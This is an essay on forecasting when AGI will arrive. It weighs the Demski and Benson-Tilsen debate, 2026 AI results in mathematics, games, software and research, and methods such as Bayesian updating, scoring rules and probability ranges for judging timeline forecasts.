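Demski didn't think the models' flaws were fundamental either. He had once believed that their design couldn't represent human concepts, and that they therefore had to memorize many cases where a person would learn one general rule. Then he read about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Some of these models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, which his old view implied was impossible. Benson-Tilsen asked what this proved, since GPT-2 was far worse than the models of 2025. Demski answered that the BabyLM teams had small budgets, and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level.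 The BabyLM results refute his old view, but his claim about a larger effort is still a guess.

Finally, Demski thought that AI could speed up research without much creativity. An attendee at the live debate had suggested that language models might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. After a reader pointed out that this would include every provable theorem in mathematics, Demski agreed that he should have limited the amount of computation. He thought AI research had suffered for fifty years because nobody combined the insights of individual papers into one system. He gave a 30% chance that people would create strongly superhuman AI within a few more years if AI tools could search all existing ideas and turn them into working code. That figure assumes the tools arrive, so the overall chance by this route must be lower.

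### The missing update

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen agrees that language models are surprisingly general and should shorten timelines somewhat. But he thinks people who cite conversation as evidence for short timelines have overlooked a second update, which he calls the "missing update". If a machine can chat fluently and still lack much of general intelligence, then chatting requires less of it than people had supposed.

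Suppose that before language models, someone gives a 10% chance that AGI is near and, independently, an 80% chance that fluent conversation needs most of what AGI needs. If it does, assume that a fluent machine appears only if AGI is near. If it doesn't, a fluent machine appears either way. There is then a 10% chance that a fluent machine appears and AGI is near, and a 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% chance that one appears and AGI is far off. After meeting a fluent machine, this person's credence that AGI is near should be

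0.10 / (0.10 + 0.18) = 0.36

or 36%. But their credence that conversation needs most of general intelligence should also fall, from 80% to 29%. Someone who forgets the second change, and remains certain that conversation needs general intelligence, will conclude that AGI must be near.

Language models' mistakes are also evidence. Benson-Tilsen points out that when a person says certain things about category theory, we can infer that they have a feel for the underlying mathematics and will recognize it in new settings. The same inference fails for language models. Suppose a fluent machine has a 70% chance of handling new problems as clumsily as these models do if conversation is easy, but only a 10% chance if conversation needs most of general intelligence. Accounting for this clumsiness lowers credence that AGI is near from 36% to 15%, not much above the 10% it started from.

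Demski would dispute the 10% chance of clumsiness. He admitted that he had expected this level of fluency to come with more "actual understanding" and was surprised when it didn't. But in one of the two scenarios he takes seriously, his only mistake was imagining that everything would come at once. On that view, we should expect a fluent machine to make silly mistakes shortly before AGI, just as early aeroplanes and cars were clumsy. If the chance of clumsiness is 70% in both cases, the mistakes are not evidence either way and the credence stays at 36%.

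### Two dams

Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. For a long time the water was less than an inch deep, but now it is several feet deep, and he worried that the dam would soon overflow. He imagined Benson-Tilsen replying that the dam is very tall, and that it would be a big coincidence if they were there just before it overflowed.

Benson-Tilsen gave a different answer. He agreed that the rising water was alarming, but attributed the recent rise to another dam upstream, which somebody had opened in stages until it was fully open and could not be opened any further. This dam stands for the stock of human writing that AI companies have distilled into their models. Other tributaries have their own dams, but he didn't know how many there were, or how many would have to open to cause a flood.

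Demski replied that the gains from training models on human knowledge were far from over. He thought they would also set off a second burst of progress, because models that had absorbed this knowledge would help researchers combine and apply it.

If Benson-Tilsen's explanation is right and no other source of progress opened up, progress should have slowed after mid-2025. METR's measurements show no such slowdown. Much of the newer progress seems to come from training on problems with checkable answers, which depends less on human writing, so another source has apparently opened up. This counts only somewhat against Benson-Tilsen, because he had said that there were others. Suppose that progress this fast had an 80% chance if AGI was near and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The ratio of 2.7 would raise Demski's probability that AGI is near from 30% to 53%, but Benson-Tilsen's only from 1% to 2.6%.

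Benson-Tilsen also expects progress to continue, but for a different reason. He imagined someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and predicts that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented engines. If AI improves through a series of new ideas, a rising trend shows that people keep finding them, but not how many remain.

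### Counting one cause five times

Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that AGI is near, then learns that language models can write essays, translate, pass law exams, explain category theory and write code. Suppose also that each of these results is twice as likely if AGI is near. If the results are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which is also the factor Demski needs. The odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a credence of 78%.

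But all five results could come from one cause, training a large network on a great deal of human writing. Once we know that such training produces good essays and translations, good exam answers are unsurprising under either hypothesis. If the cause fully explains all five results, together they double the odds only once, to 2 to 9, which raises the credence to 18%.

The correct update is usually somewhere in between. The ratio for each new result should be how much more likely that result is under one hypothesis than the other, *given the earlier results*. If the first result doubles the odds and each of the other four multiplies them by 1.2, the total is 2 × 1.2⁴, or about 4.1, and the credence is 32%.

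Sceptics can make the same mistake. In 2025, language models made basic errors on new problems, wrote faulty proofs, played Pokémon badly, lost track of long tasks and needed huge amounts of data. If each of these flaws independently halved the odds, together they would reduce a 30% credence in short timelines to 1.3%. One commenter traced most of the flaws to one cause: models don't keep learning after training and have no long-term memory. If that is right, the flaws should halve the odds only once, which leaves 18%.

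### Is creativity whatever AI can't do yet?

Benson-Tilsen discounts many of AI's successes because he thinks language models hardly ever originate ideas. An idea can be original in his sense even if somebody else had it first, as long as the thinker didn't copy it. He says young children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word, whereas language models mostly copy the concept from people.

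Demski felt this was "god-of-the-gaps arguing", after the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. Creativity can be defined in many ways, and it is tempting to choose a definition that just excludes what AI has achieved. He thought models were already slightly creative, and cited the experiment in which they worked out the code of an unknown function. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models had only attached a name to ideas they already had. Demski acknowledged that a definition of creativity could also be too broad. If knowledge includes only what people have written down, a pocket calculator is creative whenever it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

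Demski's suspicion is reasonable, because anyone can explain away a success after the fact. But he conceded that his own forecast requires AI to have some creativity, depending on how creativity is defined, since models with none couldn't produce the wave of innovation he expects.

The best way to avoid changing the standard as AI improves is to name the test in advance. Benson-Tilsen did this reluctantly, because he thinks that people often demand concrete predictions instead of trying to understand an idea, and that benchmarks favour short tasks with clear scores, which suit current AI best. Still, he predicted that within the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many original mathematical concepts, do insightful science on their own, or match current models after training on 1/300 as much data. Others in the discussion named tests of software work and game-playing.

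### Original mathematical concepts

Benson-Tilsen's test requires AI to create many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as the ones humans create. AI has made great progress in mathematics since the test was proposed, but mostly in solving problems rather than creating concepts.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved. The later score is on 43 problems, after Epoch corrected errors in the original set of 50. Demski expected AI to do well wherever a computer can check the answers. Benson-Tilsen predicted "very impressive things" on the parts of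 mathematics that reward symbol manipulation. The result fits both views, although the rise from 5% to nearly 98% in fourteen months seems to fit Demski's better.

Open problems are a better test of originality, because nobody knows the answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand of them. Scientific American reported in 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 to the "solved" list since the previous October, mostly by finding solutions already in the literature. Two mathematicians, for example, used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to eleven more. Finding existing solutions provides little evidence of creativity.

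Some later solutions were more impressive. With a single prompt, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem that had defeated experts for 60 years (Scientific American, *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). Many earlier AI solutions had turned out to be less original than they looked, but this one used a strategy that surprised specialists, according to Nature.

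On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture of 1946. The problem is to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart, and the model found a better arrangement than the one Erdős had thought was essentially the best. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the conjecture simple to explain and mathematically deep. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* points out that people had tried and failed to settle it, and that OpenAI reportedly hadn't built the model for this problem.

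The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* gives a less exotic explanation. It says the model used ideas that mathematicians had already explored, but pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. The article adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. This explanation is close to what Demski meant by deductive closure, and is also compatible with Benson-Tilsen's claim that language models don't produce new concepts.

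Recent AI progress is incompatible with some sceptical views. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%, and argued that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. The 2026 proofs make the second claim very hard to maintain. But refuting one reason to expect AGI late doesn't move all of its probability to AGI arriving soon. Suppose someone gives 20% to "soon", 40% to Bouchard's kind of scepticism and 40% to Benson-Tilsen's. If the proofs had an 80% chance of appearing under the first view, 5% under the second and 50% under the third, the new credences are 42%, 5% and 53%. The probability of "soon" has roughly doubled, but Benson-Tilsen's view has also gained and is the most probable of the three.

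When a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to two of the Erdős problems had affected his views, he answered "Very little / hard to evaluate." He said that thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting is a narrower achievement than proving something new. He would be alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from language models' reasoning and using them in further theory, but he added that even this might be possible without much general intelligence.

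That last qualification weakens his test, because it lets him discount a success he had named in advance. But he had asked for concepts from the start, so he isn't changing his standard when he says that proofs don't count.

Epoch AI's newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), shows how much AI still can't do. It consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, selected for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Each AI system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Its score was far below its 97.6% on Tier 4, partly because the list includes only problems that had survived all earlier attempts, including those by AI. Solving even two such problems without help would have seemed extraordinary a year earlier.

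In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but not that anyone will want to build on it. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether the manuscripts contain useful concepts, so the answer could come too late to help forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

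### Insightful science without help

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude didn't make the discovery unaided, but the case may still fit Demski's near-term expectation that AI will help people combine what they already know.

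Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from two unpublished AI papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from published versions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

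Benson-Tilsen would expect AI to be good at engineering and poor at judging what is worth finding out. Demski expected language models in 2027 to do many of the things that make a smart PhD student interesting. The agents fell short of that in July 2026, but his prediction was for 2027, and two papers are a very small sample. METR reported that the models produced useless designs for AI evaluations, which points to the same weakness. Together these results are slight evidence against AGI being near, because AI would need this kind of judgement to do research by itself.

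### As good with far less data

Benson-Tilsen later decided that 300 times less data was too easy, and that he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He had in mind a model that learns from about ten times as many books as a well-read person finishes by age forty.

Suppose that person has read 1,500 books of 100,000 words each, or 150 million words. Ten times as much is 1.5 billion words. If a modern model learns from ten trillion words, its training data would have to shrink nearly 7,000-fold to reach that level. A 300-fold reduction would still leave 33 billion words, over 200 times what the person had read.

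He also ruled out copying a large model's internal activity as a shortcut. A small model can learn quickly this way, but the large one needed all the data in the first place.

Bouchard makes a similar comparison with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game over 2,500 times as fast.

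No company seems to have reported a model that passes Benson-Tilsen's test. This is weak evidence for long timelines, because companies with plenty of data and money have had little reason to try. Demski thought models lagged behind people because the easy improvements were elsewhere, rather than because of a fundamental limit. Benson-Tilsen calls the question a sideline and says models creating interesting new concepts would shorten his timelines much more.

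### Software tasks of 8 to 16 hours

Cole Wyeth, a commenter who doubted short timelines, thought Benson-Tilsen should have discussed agency, the ability to get things done. Claude had made terrible decisions when it ran a small vending-machine business, and Wyeth was sure a high-school student would have done better. If AI showed competent agency, he would give short timelines a probability of at least 75%. When another commenter asked for a more precise criterion, he said he would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours.

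By May 2026, METR's 50% time horizon had reached at least 16 hours, sooner than some well-informed people had expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and its author was surprised that the horizon had already reached about 12 hours in February.

So AI systems have reached Wyeth's number, but it is harder to say whether the tasks are realistic. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained and that none involves a back-and-forth with a person. The commenter who questioned Wyeth had proposed messy, week-long tasks in which the AI has to ask its client to clarify instructions.

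AI also does much better on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is only hours or days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon is far shorter on OpenAI's own research tasks than on METR's tasks, and that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. AI has therefore passed Wyeth's test on tidy tasks, but probably not yet on messy ones.

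Someone who raises their probability that AGI is near from 20% to 75% is treating the evidence as 12 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Benson-Tilsen would give a much lower ratio. He said in 2025 that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI soon replaced people in some jobs like managing vending machines, and that he didn't regard agency as a strong sign of AGI within five years. Chess programs had reached difficult goals decades earlier. He and Wyeth agreed that short timelines were too popular, but the same result should change Wyeth's estimate far more than Benson-Tilsen's.

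### Learning to play games

Demski predicted that companies would soon train their models to play games. He said he would move significantly towards longer timelines if the models still played worse than a child at the end of 2025. He excluded Pokémon, because it had become famous as a test and companies might train for it specifically.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is probably the closest to a fair test. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out what to do. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time of release scored 0.5%. Demski's condition had apparently been met, so he should have lengthened his timelines.

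He would then have had to shorten them again. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software around the model. The lower score comes from a setup that treats every company's models alike, and the higher one from features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. ARC Prize regards 62.7% as the fair comparison and does not claim that the model is AGI. The 37-point gap also shows that part of what looks like a missing ability may be a problem that ordinary engineering can fix, as Demski often argued.

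This result seems to favour short timelines more than the high scores in mathematics do. Benson-Tilsen wrote in a 2023 essay that language models wouldn't quickly pick up new analogies or form new concepts as people do, and working out an unfamiliar game appears to require some of that. But companies can train models on thousands of similar games, and he expected such training to bring fairly easy gains. He would probably want to see how a model handles a kind of problem that nobody had thought to train it for.

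### Speeding up AI research

Demski's forecast depends heavily on AI helping to build better AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the exact figures may be unreliable. METR, an outside organisation, found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

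Demski expected something like this, but Benson-Tilsen never denied that it would happen. His doubts were about the research that leads to AGI, and he said he was making almost no claim about how fast companies could do what they were already doing. Rapid growth in the share of work that Claude leads would disprove his view only if that work included the search for missing ideas.

Ramez Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly on OpenAI's real research tasks than on METR's tasks, which would be evidence against short timelines. But growth on OpenAI's tasks looked slow only at the 80% success rate, so his argument should somewhat lower the probability a forecast gives to short timelines, without reversing the forecast.

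The timing of new training methods would be a clearer test. The two large changes that Demski counted came 22 months apart, the second in September 2024. He predicted that changes of that size would come more and more often as AI took over the hard work of research. At the old pace, the next one would come around July 2026. If several arrive in the year or two after that, it will be much harder for Benson-Tilsen to argue that AI is speeding up only the wrong kind of research.

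### How far the 2026 results move the odds

Some of these results overlap as evidence. The Tier 4 score, the Erdős proofs and the OpenAI manuscripts probably share a cause, because training on checkable problems makes a model better at every kind of mathematics. The table therefore groups the evidence and gives each group one likelihood ratio per column, with one column for readers who lean towards Benson-Tilsen's explanations and another for those who lean towards Demski's. The ratios are rough judgements.

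| Evidence from 2026 | Sceptical ratio | Favourable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.5 | 3 |
| Games and long software tasks | 1.2 | 2 |
| AI doing scientific and AI research | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| All three, if independent | 1.4 | 9 |

The range in the research row starts below 1 because the rejected papers and useless evaluation designs could outweigh the faster progress at Anthropic. A credence of 10% rises to 14% with the sceptical ratios and to 50% with the favourable ones. A credence of 1% rises to between 1.4% and 8%. The favourable total is probably too high, since training on tasks that a computer can score also helps with games and software.

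Davidson left out the evidence from a machine that could hold a conversation, as well as the year's results. In the earlier calculation, such a machine multiplied the odds by 5 if its mistakes carried no information, and by about 1.6 if they suggested that conversation was easy. Combining these factors with the table's totals gives a ratio between 2 and 45. Demski's factor of 32 is within that range, but a forecaster can reach it only by taking something close to the favourable view at almost every step.

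## How can anyone tell whether a timeline forecast is too confident?

Weather forecasters can check their *calibration*, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can check a timeline this way. Demski's 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and Benson-Tilsen's 1% both allow for either outcome, so the result won't prove either forecast wrong.

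### Scoring a single outcome

One outcome can still favour one forecast over another, and scoring rules measure by how much. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

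logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual result)

Lower scores are better under both rules.

| Forecast | Brier, if AGI arrives | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if AGI arrives | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Both rules reward honesty, because someone who thinks an event is 30% likely can expect the best score by saying 30%. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and result, the same person would do best on average by saying 0%.

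Under the logarithmic score, the 1% forecast scores 3.4 points worse than the 30% forecast if AGI arrives, but only 0.35 points better if it doesn't. So the 30% forecast has the better expected score if the real chance is above about 9%. Under the Brier score, that threshold is about 15%.

Differences in logarithmic score are the logarithms of likelihood ratios. AGI's arrival by the deadline is 30 times as probable under Demski's forecast as under Benson-Tilsen's, while its absence is only 1.4 times as probable under Benson-Tilsen's as under Demski's. Someone who starts with equal trust in the two forecasts should become 97% confident that Demski's was the better one if AGI arrives by the deadline, but only 59% confident in Benson-Tilsen's if it doesn't. Nine independent events forecast with these same probabilities would all have to fail to happen before the evidence favoured Benson-Tilsen's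 1% forecast by more than 20 to 1.

### Track records on nearer questions

Forecasters can build a track record sooner by predicting things that happen every year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly good. They predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best system reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on a set of software problems (88% predicted, 81% actual) and too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% predicted, 82% actual).

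The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's out-of-date starting figure caused part of the error, but even threefold growth from the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

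The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are far too few to show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but they do show that a good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy on other questions.

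Other groups have had more trouble predicting benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert, who expects AGI around 2050, had been underestimating it.

The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares events with their own scenario by estimating a "pace of progress". If AI takes a year to reach a level that the scenario predicted it would reach in six months, the pace is 50%. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised this to about 75% in July, after a preliminary look at newer data. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

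Authors who grade their own forecasts choose what to count and how to average it. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or 84% in February. They chose the less flattering method, which is somewhat reassuring. Their scenario was also faster than either man's median at publication (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland), so they should have expected a pace below 100%.

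The result also depends on what people measure. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months *ahead* of the scenario. That lead is very uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times.

Metaculus has a long record of AGI forecasts, but until AGI arrives, nobody can say which changes in those forecasts were improvements. Its users' expected wait fell from about fifty years to about five within a five-year period. Between 2025 and 2026 their median moved later, reaching 2033 by early 2026.

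### Does skill at benchmarks carry over to AGI?

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions a naive inference from the 2025 results. The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, so perhaps their median of 2030 for human-level AI is about right too.

Epoch AI found that forecasts from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as forecasts from those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so one group would have done better if benchmarks had risen much faster or slower than expected, but they rose at roughly the speed both groups had predicted.

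Skill on yearly questions shows that a person follows the field and reasons carefully with numbers, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge what AGI would require. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree mainly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, and a perfect forecast of next year's scores wouldn't settle that. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters, although she had moved her own median for transformative AI by ten years in 2022.

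### The same question in different words

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers about AGI in two ways. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another was asked the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two groups' forecasts should have been close, but they were almost seventy years apart.

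The researchers also asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The last column of the table converts each wait into a chance of arrival within five years, assuming a constant chance per year.

| Question | Wait until 50% | Chance within five years |
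|---|---|---|
| All tasks, naming years | 17 years | 18% |
| All tasks, naming probabilities | 34 years | 10% |
| All tasks, both forms combined | 24 years | 13% |
| All occupations | 93 years | 4% |

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only in the question about tasks were people told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the one about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and tried to think of a job that machines would automate last. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate probably made full automation seem further off.

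The gap remained when AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, gives median dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The survey still has some use, since both dates moved earlier. But a single figure from it, quoted without the question, can support almost any view of what AI researchers think.

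Readers can also mistake a prediction of what experts will say for the probability of an event. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, describes how the institute corrected its explanation of a 23% figure. The original report had presented this as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say progress most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid.

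### When a forecast keeps moving

A forecast should change when evidence arrives, but people shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. Suppose someone now gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. They think there is an 80% chance that by next year they will say 50%, and a 20% chance that they will say 10%. Then they should already say

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A long run of changes in one direction is therefore a warning. The AI Impacts median for tasks moved from 2061 to 2060, then to 2047 and 2042. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in April, August and November 2026. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so a run of three is only a weak warning on its own.

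The reasons for the moves are more informative. In April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New data had arrived, but Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a coder would need from three years to one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complained that many people who shortened their timelines in November were only correcting an earlier failure to update. He thought they should have given more weight to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

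Demski's timelines moved for a worse reason, depending on whom he had talked to last. Suppose talking to Benson-Tilsen would leave him at 10% and talking to Kokotajlo at 50%, and he trusts their judgment equally. If he already knows their arguments, he should say 30% no matter which of them he talked to last.

### Resilience

A credence is *resilient* if new evidence would change it little. Two people can both give 10% to an event, yet their credences can differ greatly in resilience. In Davidson's terms, one person might have a record of one success in 10 imaginary trials and the other 100 successes in 1,000. One more success would raise the first person's credence to 18% and barely change the second person's.

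Low resilience doesn't make a credence wrong. Someone who has never seen a particular coin should give heads 50%, just like someone who has tossed it ten thousand times and got heads about half the time. But the first person should expect to learn more from the next few tosses, and perhaps delay an expensive decision until they have seen some.

People who call a timeline "too confident" may be objecting to the probability or to its resilience, meaning how little new evidence would change it. Demski's 30% would be a reasonable average of several views if he expected the next year's results to change it a lot. If no likely result would change it much, he would need to explain why, given how recently he had held other views.

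### Would a range be better?

Some philosophers think that people with poor evidence should hold a range of credences, or an *imprecise probability*, instead of a single number. Someone who has read both sides of the dialogue may think the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 1% and 30% but see no reason to prefer 12% to 14%. Saying "12%" would suggest more evidence than this person has. The survey results support this view, because people whose answers double with a change of wording probably had no exact number in mind.

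But the ends of the range need a justification too. It is hard to explain why the range should start at 1% rather than 0.5%, and that choice matters as much as picking a single number. Strong evidence can also widen a range. If something happens that is ten times as likely under short timelines as otherwise, a range of 1% to 30% becomes 9% to 81%. A defender can reply that the ratio between the odds at the two ends hasn't changed, but someone with a range of 9% to 81% still has little idea what to do.

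Giving a range of probabilities instead of a single one can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose bet A pays $90 if AGI arrives by 2030 and loses $10 if it doesn't, while bet B loses $80 if AGI arrives by then and pays $12 if it doesn't. If the probability of AGI by 2030 is 1%, A loses money on average and B makes money, and at 30% the reverse is true. Someone whose range runs from 1% to 30% could therefore refuse both bets, although taking both guarantees a profit of at least $2. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one, because A is worth taking above 10% and B below 13%.

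Defenders of probability ranges can add a rule requiring people to consider the bets together, but real decisions rarely come in pairs like that. For timelines, it seems better to give one probability and say how far it might move. A forecaster could say "about 12%, but a month of study could take it to 5% or 25%", which shows the uncertainty and still gives people a number to act on.

### One in a thousand, and almost certain

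Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and suggested that the best guess might be below 1 in 10,000. Bouchard later put the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000. By contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030".

A base rate shows how much evidence each claim needs. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, AGI has a 1.9% chance of arriving in the seven years from 2026 to 2032. To lower that to 0.1%, Bouchard needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as if it will. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the evidence must be 190 times as likely. If "almost certainly" means 95%, and Amodei's milestone is roughly AGI, Amodei needs evidence that is more than 1,000 times as likely if AGI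 will arrive by then as if it won't.

Bouchard's case is strongest against the idea that larger training runs will be enough. Bouchard cites Toby Ord's calculation that increasing reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard also argues that AI can't learn from video the way it learns from text, and that many jobs leave almost no records to learn from. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions.

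If these arguments are right, they rule out one route to AGI but not a new method that needs less power and data. Bouchard says that nobody knows when researchers will solve learning from video, and that uncertainty is hard to reconcile with odds of 999 to 1. In another discussion, a sceptic argued that even a new method discovered soon would almost certainly take more than seven years to produce AGI. A reader replied that language models had gone from an obscure paper in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams in seven years. The sceptic answered that they still weren't AGI, which is true, but progress that fast makes it difficult to rule out somewhat faster progress with a new method.

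Someone who gives a very low probability also has to allow for their argument being wrong. Suppose a person is 99% sure of an argument that AGI by 2032 is impossible, and would give AGI by then a 10% chance if the argument failed. Their forecast should then be 1% × 10% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. They would have to be considerably more than 99% sure of the argument to go well below that.

One of Bouchard's supporting claims was that no language model had ever had a correct and novel idea. That claim has already turned out to be false, and the evidence against it keeps growing. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Evidence that is 16 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not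 would raise the probability of near-term AGI from 0.1% to 1.6%. Bouchard's main argument is about how slowly AI learns, so the false claim may justify a smaller change. But someone who was more than 99.9% sure that AGI was not near should ask how a false claim became part of their case.

Amodei would need a different kind of evidence, showing that systems like Anthropic's already have, or will very soon have, everything that AGI requires, and that neither a shortage of computing power nor a government would delay it past 2030. Rapid progress makes this more plausible, but "almost certainly" allows only a small chance of an obstacle that nobody has noticed. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* allows a much larger one, giving a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Part of the remaining 25% covers the possibility that its author is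 "fundamentally wrong about everything".

### Broad timelines

In 2026 Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. So many well-informed people disagree about timelines that a narrow forecast implies nearly all the others are mistaken. He thinks a person should expect an equally well-informed colleague to see things more clearly about half the time.

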